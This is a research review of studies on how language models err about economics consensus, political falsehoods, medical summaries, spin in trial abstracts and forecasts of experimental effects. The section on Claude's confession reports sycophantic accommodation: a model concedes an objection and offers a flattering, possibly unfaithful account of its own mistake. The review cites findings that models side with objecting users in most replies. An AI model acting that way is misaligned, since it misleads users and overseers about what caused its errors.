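Lee and colleagues' answer key has one right answer for each question, but a panel of economists often gives several answers. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models with panels of leading academic economists whom the Clark Center has polled about economic policy since 2011. The models read 885 statements and chose an answer to each, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". An answer counted as right if it matched the economists' most common vote. The test compares the models' judgement with the consensus, and there is no particular study for them to recall.

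The models' rates of matching the panel's most common vote ranged from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. A typical economist on the panel matched it 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models.

The models did worse on recent statements, mainly because the economists were more divided about them. After Gürdal and Torul adjusted for how far the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain, the effect of the year shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant. This is partly arithmetic, because when 40% of a panel agrees with a statement and the rest are spread across the other answers, a reasonable answer can easily miss the most common one.

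The models' agreement with one another is more telling. On the one-third of statements that divided economists most, two models gave the same answer 61.0% of the time, compared with 31.2% for two economists. Models almost never choose "strongly agree", and using fewer of the options makes matches more likely. But their votes were also more closely correlated across all the statements (0.65 for pairs of models, 0.37 for pairs of economists). Models answered "uncertain" 12.5% of the time, compared with about 26% among economists who gave an opinion. The rate for individual models ranged from under 1% for Grok 4.1 to about a third for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

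Language models often give similar answers to questions that economists have not settled. If the same tendency also affects their answers when they recall a study incompletely, asking models from several companies what the study found would produce similar errors.

Which political side the shared view favours depends on the measure. Judged by their votes, 10 of the 15 models agreed more with economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour markets, than with those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. The differences were small. Of the five models that Gürdal and Torul report in detail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference. It was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match the Chicago and Hoover economists than to match economists at other institutions, and 1.9 points more likely to match those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley.

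The models' written reasons leaned in the opposite direction from their votes. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write answers in the style of Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whom they treat as more interventionist, and John Cochrane of Hoover, whom they treat as market-oriented. They then used software to compare the meaning of these answers with that of the models' reasons. On the 346 statements where the two simulated economists clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons closer to the simulated Acemoglu's. The votes are better evidence, because the real economists did not take part and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models under test. The votes still do not contradict Lee and colleagues' result, because matching a group of economists is a different task from predicting a published finding.

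Thirteen of the models also matched Nobel laureates more often than other economists on the same statement, by between 0.7 and 3.0 points. Gürdal and Torul suggest that famous economists' views carry more weight in the training text. The models might equally be matching the majority, if laureates vote with the majority more often than other economists do.

Memory probably contributes to some of these answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error jumped by 0.21 points on the five-point scale for statements that the Clark Center published after the model's training data ended. Claude 3 Haiku, the only other model Gürdal and Torul checked this way, showed no such jump.

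### Questions about political falsehoods

In August 2026 the American research institute Just Facts published an audit of four paid chatbots. Its president, James Agresti, described the audit in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance*. AllSides, in its *Just Facts* entry, rates the institute as centrist but places its founders on the right, while Media Bias/Fact Check, in its own *Just Facts* entry, rates the institute as right of centre with a mixed record on factual reporting.

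Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each built around a falsehood that it attributed to the left or the right. One question was whether inflation-adjusted government funding per college student had fallen since 2000. Funding had risen by 31%, but Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had said it fell. Another was whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other country, as Donald Trump had claimed. It ranked fifth among 36 developed countries.

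The article gives scores as percentages and a total of 74 wrong answers. Those figures are consistent with a split of 33 questions about falsehoods from the right and 67 about falsehoods from the left, and the counts in the last two columns are based on that split.

| Chatbot | Correct on falsehoods from the right | Correct on falsehoods from the left | Wrong answers, right | Wrong answers, left |
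|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 94% | 75% | 2 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 76% | 3 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 81% | 3 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73% | 84% | 9 | 11 |

The test had twice as many questions about falsehoods from the left as from the right, so percentages are a fairer comparison than the number of wrong answers. Grok, for example, got a higher percentage wrong on falsehoods from the right, but gave slightly more wrong answers about those from the left.

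Only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant at the 95% level. If none of the four chatbots leaned either way, at least one would still pass that threshold about 19% of the time, assuming their results were independent.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Just Facts decided which falsehoods to include, and it drew many of the questions from its own online quiz. If it chose subtler falsehoods from the left than from the right, even a neutral chatbot would seem to lean left. But that would not explain why Grok did worse than the others on one set of questions and better on the other, since all four answered the same ones. The audit is therefore better evidence of a difference between Grok and the other three than of which chatbot is closest to neutral.

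Just Facts wrote down its plan before testing and used new accounts under an email address unconnected to the institute, so the chatbots had no history that could reveal its views. It also asked the chatbots for sources, so it is unclear how much of their answers came from memory. They listed 419 sources, but 104 of them were pages that did not exist, so the list does not show where an answer came from.

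### Why Claude's confession is weak evidence

One question was directly about the results of particular studies. In the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines, was the overall death rate higher among people who received the vaccine or the placebo? Just Facts's answer was "about the same". Around 0.1% of each group died, and the 13% relative difference was not statistically significant. Claude answered that the rate was higher in the vaccine group.

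Claude later cautioned that the difference was not significant and that real-world evidence had since "reversed" it. Just Facts objected that such evidence is prone to bias and could not reverse the results of randomised trials. Claude agreed and wrote that "deferring to institutional consensus caused me to misrepresent the actual evidentiary hierarchy".

Claude's recall error does not fit its apparent report that it leans toward institutionally favoured conclusions. Health authorities recommended the vaccines, but Claude had wrongly said that more vaccinated people died. Deference could explain only the caveat about later evidence. "Reversed" was also a poor description, because the trials had not established a difference that later evidence could reverse.

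The objection had also shown Claude what mistake to admit, because it ranked randomised trials above the evidence Claude had cited. Chatbots usually accommodate a user who objects. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models' answers with scripted objections. The models apologised, praised or otherwise sided with the user in 85% of their replies but kept their original claim in 65%. They apologised explicitly in 33%, and kept the original claim in 59% of those replies. An apology is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer, and a worse one to what caused a mistake.

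*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even a challenge containing no new information can help a model correct itself if the model can reason before replying. Claude's revised view of the vaccine evidence could therefore be an improvement, whether or not Claude was right about what caused the mistake.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why a model's stated reason for an answer can differ from what produced the answer. The model generates its explanation in a separate computation that starts from the answer it has already given. That computation may draw on whatever drove the answer or build a plausible story from the conversation alone, and the text can be the same in either case. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a tendency to please the user can also shape an explanation. In Claude's case, "institutional consensus" was a plausible story that suited the person asking.

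A model can also be good at naming a bias without judging any better. Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. When the models explained their choices after seeing the correct ages, one mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. In the basic version of the test, that model had the lowest accuracy of the six, 23%, and the highest average confidence, 88%. It may well have been right about the stereotyping, but three exam answers are a very small test.

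A model's explanations can still help predict its behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behavior with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Claude's remark is a reasonable hypothesis that a tester could check. If deference causes its errors, Claude should misremember trials more often when their results conflict with an official position than when no official position exists. The tester could also accuse Claude, in a fresh conversation, of giving too much weight to critics of official bodies. If Claude confessed to that just as readily, neither confession would be informative.

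### News answers scored for error and slant

Forum AI, co-founded by Meta's former head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, released a much larger audit in May 2026. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the company put 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs to four chatbots and scored 12,542 responses. About 30% contained at least one factual error, and almost a quarter failed a check for political neutrality.

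| Chatbot | Responses with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 16 to the left for each one to the right |
| Gemini | 25% | 5 to the left for each one to the right |
| Claude | 41% | 13 to the left for each one to the right |
| Grok | 43% | 4 to the right for each one to the left |

Forum AI scored error and slant separately, so the two columns together do not show that most of the chatbots' factual errors favour the left. A chatbot can describe accurate statistics in a slanted way, and many of the errors, such as a share price off by a few dollars, have no political direction. ChatGPT had the most lopsided neutrality failures and by far the fewest errors, so chatbots with a stronger slant did not consistently make more mistakes.

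The exact rates are also uncertain because Forum AI graded the responses with its own AI model, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time, which leaves a 14% disagreement rate, higher than ChatGPT's error rate. Grading errors seem less likely to explain why Grok slanted in the opposite direction from the other chatbots, especially since Grok also differed from the others in the Just Facts audit.

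The chatbots cited web pages, so their errors could come from searching or reading as well as from memory. In one comparison of childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all exaggerated how unusual the United States is, by overstating American costs, understating costs abroad or misreading international benchmarks. These errors are directional, but Forum AI chose the example for its write-up, so it may not be typical. Roughly 3,800 of the responses contained an error, and sorting those errors by the conclusion they favour would show how typical it is.

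## Tests with the study in front of the model

When a model has a study's text in front of it, forgetting can't explain errors that are mostly in one direction. Researchers have looked for such errors using abstracts, full papers and deliberately altered evidence. These tests measure reading, judgement and writing instead of recall, and the errors found were not all in the same direction.

### Summaries that widen the claim

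Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, including 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than the original. A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category without saying how many members it covered ("parental warmth is protective"), put the result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A past-tense statement about the people studied, with no recommendation, counted as restricted. Two coders classified the texts, and a third, who did not know where each text came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed with the classifications.

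One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense turns a result about the participants into a claim about coffee drinkers in general. This summary broadened a null result without making it more positive, but other summaries broadened results and made them more positive. For example, an abstract reported that a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries was safe and "could be performed successfully", and DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

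DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B had the highest rates of overgeneralisation, between 26% and 73% depending on the model and the prompt. Each rate is the percentage of summaries with broad conclusions minus the percentage of source texts with them. For example, when ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, 65 of its summaries had broad conclusions, compared with 20 of the abstracts, a difference of 45 percentage points.

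Of those 100 abstracts, 80 had restricted conclusions, so the models had four times as many chances to broaden a conclusion as to narrow one. The table therefore gives each kind of error as a share of the abstracts where it was possible, calculated from the published counts. The accuracy prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Restricted conclusions broadened, plain prompt | Broad conclusions narrowed, plain prompt | Restricted conclusions broadened, accuracy prompt | Broad conclusions narrowed, accuracy prompt |
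|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 10% | 91% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 15% | 76% | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 15% | 84% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The figures for narrowing are rough because there were only 20 broad abstracts, so each one changes the rate by 5 percentage points. Still, LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o clearly erred toward broader claims, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the plain prompt broadened and narrowed claims about equally often.

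Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to broaden a conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. Across all the abstract summaries, the request nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, but they did not test this. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chat apps do not let users change that setting.

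The finding that newer models were worse depends heavily on the results for ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. On the 100 medical abstracts with the plain prompt, the older GPT-4 Turbo drew 50 broad conclusions, more than DeepSeek (46) or ChatGPT-4.5 (41). The count rose within the Claude family, from 19 for Claude 2 to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

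For the 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If a third of the experts' summaries had been broad, that ratio would mean that about 71% of the models' were, roughly twice as many, so the common description "five times more likely" overstates the difference. The experts' summaries were about as restrained as the articles, but the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broader conclusions.

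*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different task. In the study, 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated 18 research conclusions, each worded as a general statement, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". The models rated the general statements as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than most scientists did. These ratings would fit with a tendency in models to write general statements, but the study did not ask them to summarise anything.

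Measuring the signed error of recalled effect sizes would miss this kind of error, because a general statement usually contains no number. The error would matter when someone asks whether a treatment works for people the trial did not include.

### Drawing a conclusion from several studies

Reading becomes harder when the model has to combine studies. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) built MedEvidence, a test of 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave 24 models the studies that the reviewers had used, as full text where the licence allowed it and otherwise as abstracts. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compared with the same outcome with another, and the possible answers are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data".

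On MedEvidence, the best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4% of the time. In Wang and Chen's test, GPT-4o-mini matched over 90% of Cochrane verdicts when it could read the review's abstract. The two tests used different questions and labels, but the gap suggests that models can repeat a conclusion far more easily than they can draw it from the underlying studies. A few of the MedEvidence errors are trivial, such as a correct answer from DeepSeek V3 that was marked wrong because it was in bold type.

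Polzak and colleagues found that the models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", slightly worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly. Llama 3.3 70B was the best model on "higher" and "lower" but poor on "no difference" and "insufficient data". It seems to lean toward reporting an effect, as GPT-4o-mini did in its closed-book answers about reviews. The effect isn't necessarily good news, since "higher" could mean more deaths or infections.

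The researchers conclude that the models lack scepticism toward weak studies, but the two statistics they offer support this less than they appear to. The first is that the models were less accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. But "uncertain effect" verdicts come with low ratings almost by definition, so difficulty with that verdict alone could produce much of the pattern. The second is that DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every source agreed with the review's verdict and 41.21% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 itself judged which sources agreed. When a question has only one source, that source counts as agreeing only if DeepSeek V3 reached the right answer from it.

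One trial gave people with Parkinson's disease either methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin) or a placebo, and reported that fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups' improvements with each other, which is the comparison needed to judge the drug's effect, and found no difference. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered that fatigue was lower with the drug, citing the significant improvement that the trial's abstract emphasised. A longer prompt that told models to grade the quality of each study did not fix the problem, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

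Newer models can also err in the other direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol up to 16 real results from biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. A hypothesis might be, for example, that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. Half of the hypotheses were true, but the models' probabilities averaged below 50%. The models could tell likelier hypotheses from less likely ones, but their squared errors were not significantly lower than if they had always answered 50%.

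The low probabilities may reflect a sensible expectation that most specific guesses about genes will fail. This test would penalise that expectation because the researchers had artificially balanced the hypotheses. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities somewhat. Igoe and colleagues also found that models tended to change their probabilities after each result by more than the outcomes justified. This overreaction fits the complaint about scepticism better than the low averages do, because it means a study on either side can sway a model too far.

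### Results on either side of p = 0.05

People often treat similar results as different because only one is statistically significant. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) gave 12 models short descriptions of invented studies, changing only the p-value between versions. They repeated each version 100 times.

In one study, terminally ill patients who wrote every day about their blessings lived for 8.2 months on average, and patients who wrote about other people's misfortunes lived for 7.5. The models were asked which group had lived longer, on average, in that study. The p-value doesn't affect the answer, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. ChatGPT 4o nearly always answered correctly when the answer options stated that they referred only to the people in the study. But Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the groups were no different in 776 of 3,000 attempts with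 that wording, and in 1,566 of 3,000 without it.

Another question described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and asked which drug gave a new patient the better chance. All five versions of ChatGPT treated a p-value of 0.049 differently from one of 0.051. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is 1 − p/2, or 97.55% in the first case and 97.45% in the second. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, made the same mistake. Reminding the models of the American Statistical Association's advice not to base conclusions only on a threshold did not help. McShane and Gal had found the same habit in human researchers.

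These errors lean toward the null rather than toward positive results, because a model that rejects drug A at p = 0.051 understates the evidence for a benefit. If the same habit affects recall, a model might remember an 8-point difference as no difference when its p-value was just above the threshold, and treat a result with a p-value just below it as settled.

The habit could also explain why the better models in MedEvidence often confused "uncertain effect" with "no difference". One question was about letting pupils and staff who had been near a COVID-19 case attend school if they tested negative every day, instead of isolating for 10 days. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the study had found no significant difference. None of the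 24 models got this question right.

### When the supplied evidence is absurd

If models had a consistent bias toward what experts believe, it should be strongest when a text contradicts common knowledge. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the name of the treatment throughout the question and the studies. The replacements were made-up words, unrelated medical treatments, everyday objects such as a bowling ball, and dangerous substances such as heroin and mustard gas. The rest of each text stayed the same, so a model might read a report of a real trial with "SIM card" in place of the treatment's name.

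Nine models answered the questions with and without the studies. Without them, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain", which suggests they had some idea the treatments were implausible. With the studies, they mostly reached the conclusion the text supported, much as they did for the real treatments. A prompt that encouraged scepticism raised the number of "uncertain" answers only modestly. Even then, no model answered "uncertain" much more often for the absurd treatments than for the real ones, and the average increases were below 13 percentage points.

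The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned the problem. One model wrote that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment, and another wrote that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. But for the dangerous substances, up to 80% of the answers that used the studies showed no sign that anything was wrong.

In this test, w in the shrinkage formula is the weight on the supplied text rather than on memory. A fixed pull toward consensus would keep w well below 1 even when the text is clear. But prior expectations about heroin barely affected the models' answers, so w was close to 1. When closed-book answers lean toward consensus, the cause is therefore more likely a weak memory of the study than a refusal to report unwelcome results.

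The test is limited evidence about consensus. The questions were about what the studies showed, so following the text was arguably correct, and a model may have interpreted "SIM card" as an odd product name because every other detail came from a real medical trial. There is also no large literature on treating patients with bowling balls that could conflict with the text. Mo and colleagues did not test anything like a trial in which a widely recommended vaccine failed. That would be a harder case, because models have been trained on a lot of text about vaccines and their developers may have taught them to be careful with the subject.

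### Spin in cancer trials

A model that follows a text closely will also follow its emphasis, and medical abstracts often emphasise favourable results, a practice researchers call spin. In a typical case, a trial fails on its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure, and the abstract instead highlights a subgroup of patients who did better.

Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint. The models saw only the abstract's conclusions in one round, and the title and whole abstract in another. The best model, o1, was right 92% of the time with the conclusions alone and 97% with the title and whole abstract.

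Based on the published percentages, o1 mistook an estimated 12 of the 104 failed trials for successes (roughly 12%) and 8 of the 146 successful trials for failures (roughly 5%) when it saw only the conclusions, a slight bias toward success. With the whole abstract, which includes the results, both rates were about 3%. GPT-4o misread about one in eight trials of each kind from the conclusions alone, so it showed no such bias.

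When o1 read only the conclusions of the abstracts, it classified ten failed trials as successful, a mistake it did not make when it read the whole abstracts. Six of the ten conclusions did not mention the primary endpoint. One highlighted a subgroup, and another mixed the primary endpoint with secondary ones without saying which was which. The other two stated plainly which treatment had done better, but o1 apparently did not realise that it was the comparison treatment. Among ten failed trials that o1 classified correctly from their conclusions, only one had conclusions that left out the main result for the whole trial. Comparing a model's answers from the conclusions and from the whole abstract could therefore help editors find misleading conclusions, though o1 was not asked to identify spin.

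*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to identify spin. It used 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained spin and 30 versions that researchers had rewritten to remove it. The abstracts called the treatments "treatment A" and "comparator B", so the models could not easily rely on information about the drugs from their training. On average, the 22 models correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time.

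Models that recognised spin were still influenced by it. The models rated each treatment's benefit from 0 to 10, and their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. In an earlier study with the same abstracts, the difference for human experts was 0.71. Even the models that were good at detecting spin were more affected than the experts. The models' plain-language summaries also retained the spin, since three models that read only the summaries rated treatments higher when the original abstracts had contained it.

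Some of the difference in ratings may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts changed the content as well as the tone. One original abstract gave detection rates for women with mildly abnormal smear tests, among whom a new method did better than the standard examination alone. The rewritten version gave the rates for all the women, among whom the difference was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after the original and 3 after the rewrite, and a careful reader with only the original would also have been somewhat too hopeful. But the human experts had the same incomplete information and were affected much less.

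When Yun and colleagues told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average difference fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. The models could evidently use their ability to spot spin, but often didn't unless asked. The same instruction helped less with a larger set of abstracts from other fields of medicine, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin.

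### What carries over to recall

The strongest finding about reading is that models defer to the text in front of them. This does not carry over to closed-book questions, where the model has to rely on its memory and its prior. A model that would report a study faithfully from its abstract could still lean toward consensus when recalling the same study.

Wording habits are more likely to carry over to recall, because the model writes the answer in both cases. If a model turns "patients in the trial improved" into "the treatment works" when the original sentence is in the prompt, it will probably do the same when it recalls only the gist. Treating p = 0.05 as the line between an effect and no effect could also distort answers from memory, if the model recalls the p-value or at least whether the result was significant.

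The effect of spin is harder to predict. A misleading conclusion in a prompt may sway a model, but the model's pretraining data may also have included the full paper, critical letters and later reviews. The reading tests used one abstract at a time, so they can't show how a model combines such sources in its memory.

Researchers could separate errors in reading from errors in memory by asking a model about the same trials twice, once from memory and once with the abstracts. Suppose that with the abstracts, the model takes 12% of failed trials for successes and 5% of successful trials for failures. From memory, it makes those mistakes on 40% of failed trials and 33% of successful ones. Without the abstracts, both error rates rise by 28 points, which shows that the model's memory is poor. But the gap between the two rates is 7 points in both conditions, so better memory alone would probably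 not remove it.

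## Forecasts of results the model has not seen

Recall tests often cannot separate a model's memory from its prior, as with Claude's answers about how drug programmes ended. Researchers can measure the prior alone by asking a model to forecast the results of studies that came out after its training data ended. These forecasts also indicate what the model would answer about an older study it had completely forgotten.

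### Economic experiments published in 2026

Economists often register plans for their experiments before they have results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models such plans and asked them to predict the size of specific effects without a search tool. One question was how many percentage points a new pricing scheme would add to the chance that a visitor to a shop buys something. Vivalt then matched the questions with results from papers first released in 2026. After quality checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, Vivalt used only papers released from May onwards, which left 862 questions from 21 papers.

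Astra's forecasts for these questions missed by a median of 0.053 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on an IQ-style scale. Always predicting the average effect in the other papers would have missed by a median of 0.082 standard deviations. The table gives mean squared errors, which give more weight to large misses.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, 862 questions | With sampling noise removed, 538 questions |
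|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

Sampling noise is the part of a result that depends on which people happened to take part. It accounts for almost two-fifths of Astra's squared error on the 538 questions where Vivalt could estimate it. No forecaster can predict this noise, so even a model that understood perfectly how tutoring works could not predict exactly what one tutoring trial reported. A model that remembers the trial's paper can give the right figure, because the published result includes the noise.

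Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared early, for example in a seminar abstract. The models' answers included claims of remembering some of those findings, but no such claims about findings from the papers that Vivalt kept.

However, some plans helped the models a lot by describing findings from pilot studies. Three papers with such plans supplied 611 of the 862 questions. The pilot for one of them, an experiment on nursing home admissions, had found racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points. Excluding the three papers raised Astra's mean squared error only slightly, from 0.021 to 0.023. The main analysis gives every paper equal weight, so papers with hundreds of questions do not dominate it.

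### What a slope below 1 means

Vivalt also fitted straight lines to the forecasts and results. For the papers released from May onwards, the slopes were 0.86 for Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Fable 5 and 0.86 for Astra. These appear to follow the usual convention for calibration, which predicts the result from the forecast:

reported = a + b × forecast

The slope b is 0.86, so when a forecast is 0.10 higher, the result is 0.086 higher on average. This means the forecasts are spread a little too widely. The test for shrinkage in recall instead fits the model's answer as a function of the reported result, so a slope below 1 there means the answers are too close together.

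A calibration slope below 1 does not mean that the forecasts are too high on average. Suppose a model forecasts 0.10 for one group of studies and 0.30 for an equally large group, and the results average 0.114 and 0.286. The slope is 0.86, but the low forecasts are 0.014 too low and the high ones are 0.014 too high, so the mean signed error is zero. If the results average 0.086 and 0.258 instead, the slope is the same but both groups of forecasts are too high.

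The intercept a would distinguish these cases, but Vivalt's text and tables do not report the intercepts, the mean signed errors, or separate accuracy for studies that found almost no effect. The slopes also give every question equal weight, so they depend heavily on the three papers with pilot findings.

Well-calibrated forecasts can still be much more tightly bunched than the results. If Astra's line passes close to zero, the published errors allow a rough estimate of how much. Counting every question equally, always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 0.0255, and Astra's forecasts give 0.0162. For a line through zero, the improvement is:

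0.0255 − 0.0162 = (2 × 0.86 − 1) × mean squared forecast

The mean squared forecast is therefore about 0.013. Its square root gives a typical forecast size of about 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for a typical result. A line predicting the forecast from the result would have a slope of only about 0.4, so Astra's forecasts would average about 0.2 for studies that reported an effect of 0.50.

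A forecaster who cannot tell which experiments will produce large effects does best to predict moderate effects for all of them, so this bunching is not a fault in the forecasts. But a model that used these forecasts in place of results it had forgotten would understate large effects, even though they were almost ideal as forecasts.

### How much earlier forecasts exaggerated

A much-quoted early result seems to show that language models greatly overestimate effects. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) built a system that used GPT-4 to design and run four simulated experiments, including a job interview and a bail hearing. They also asked GPT-4 to predict how strongly each of 12 causes would affect the outcomes. It got the direction right for 10 of the 12, but its predictions averaged 13.2 times the effects estimated in the simulations, and 10 of the 12 predictions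 were too high.

One prediction dominates that average. Without it, the average ratio was 5.3, so that prediction must have been about 100 times the estimated effect. Ratios become very large when the estimated effect is close to zero, and some of the causes, such as the job candidate's height, had no detectable effect. The 10 overestimates are better evidence of the direction of error, though each experiment supplied three predictions, which may share errors. The participants were also GPT-4 simulations, so the model was misjudging simulated characters rather than people.

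In a larger study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. They had it answer as various hypothetical respondents would under each version of an experiment, and took the difference between the simulated groups' answers as the predicted effect. The working-paper version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The correlation remained high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory does not explain it.

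In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the predicted effects were about twice the real ones. If a model with the same bias half remembered an experiment in which a message changed opinions by 3 points, its prior would be about 6 points. If it weighted memory and prior equally, it would recall 4.5 points. This directional error toward stronger effects would recur across the literature.

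Other studies also found that GPT-4 predicted the pattern of results better than the size of the effects. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

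Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used models to simulate participants in psychology and management experiments, and warned that the simulations may overestimate effect sizes. According to *The AI interviewer*, an early version of the study recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Because the experiments already existed, GPT-4 may have reproduced some of the findings from its training data.

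These ratios, 13.2 in 2024 and about 2 in 2026, both come from GPT-4, so the difference must come from the experiments and methods rather than from progress in the models. Exaggerating every effect by a factor of two would give a calibration slope of about 0.5, so slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 are much closer to the ideal of 1. However, Vivalt's experiments also differ from the earlier ones.

Comparing models on the same questions is a better guide to progress. Astra's mean squared error was 29% lower than GPT-5.1's, or 41% lower on the smaller set with sampling noise removed. Most of this difference arises because GPT-5.1 did worse than all the other models, and Astra was only slightly better than Opus 4.8.

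### Why realistic answers are weak evidence

Researchers who simulate respondents often check whether the simulated answers resemble real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations that pass this check also get treatment effects right. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) answered as each participant.

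On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' answers missed the real ones by 24 to 26 points on average, about as much as the predictions of two simple regressions. But the models missed the treatment effects by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. A simulation can come close to the real answers and still misjudge the effect. Suppose the real averages are 64 without a message and 66 with it, and a simulation produces 60 and 70. Each average is off by 4 points, but the simulated effect is 10 points instead of 2.

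The twofold difference is not a fair measure of how well the models predict, because Li and Ji fitted the regressions to real answers from people who had seen each message. Other results in the study do not depend on that comparison. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Showing the models real answers from similar people made their answers more realistic but usually made their estimates of the effects worse. For Claude, the error in the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

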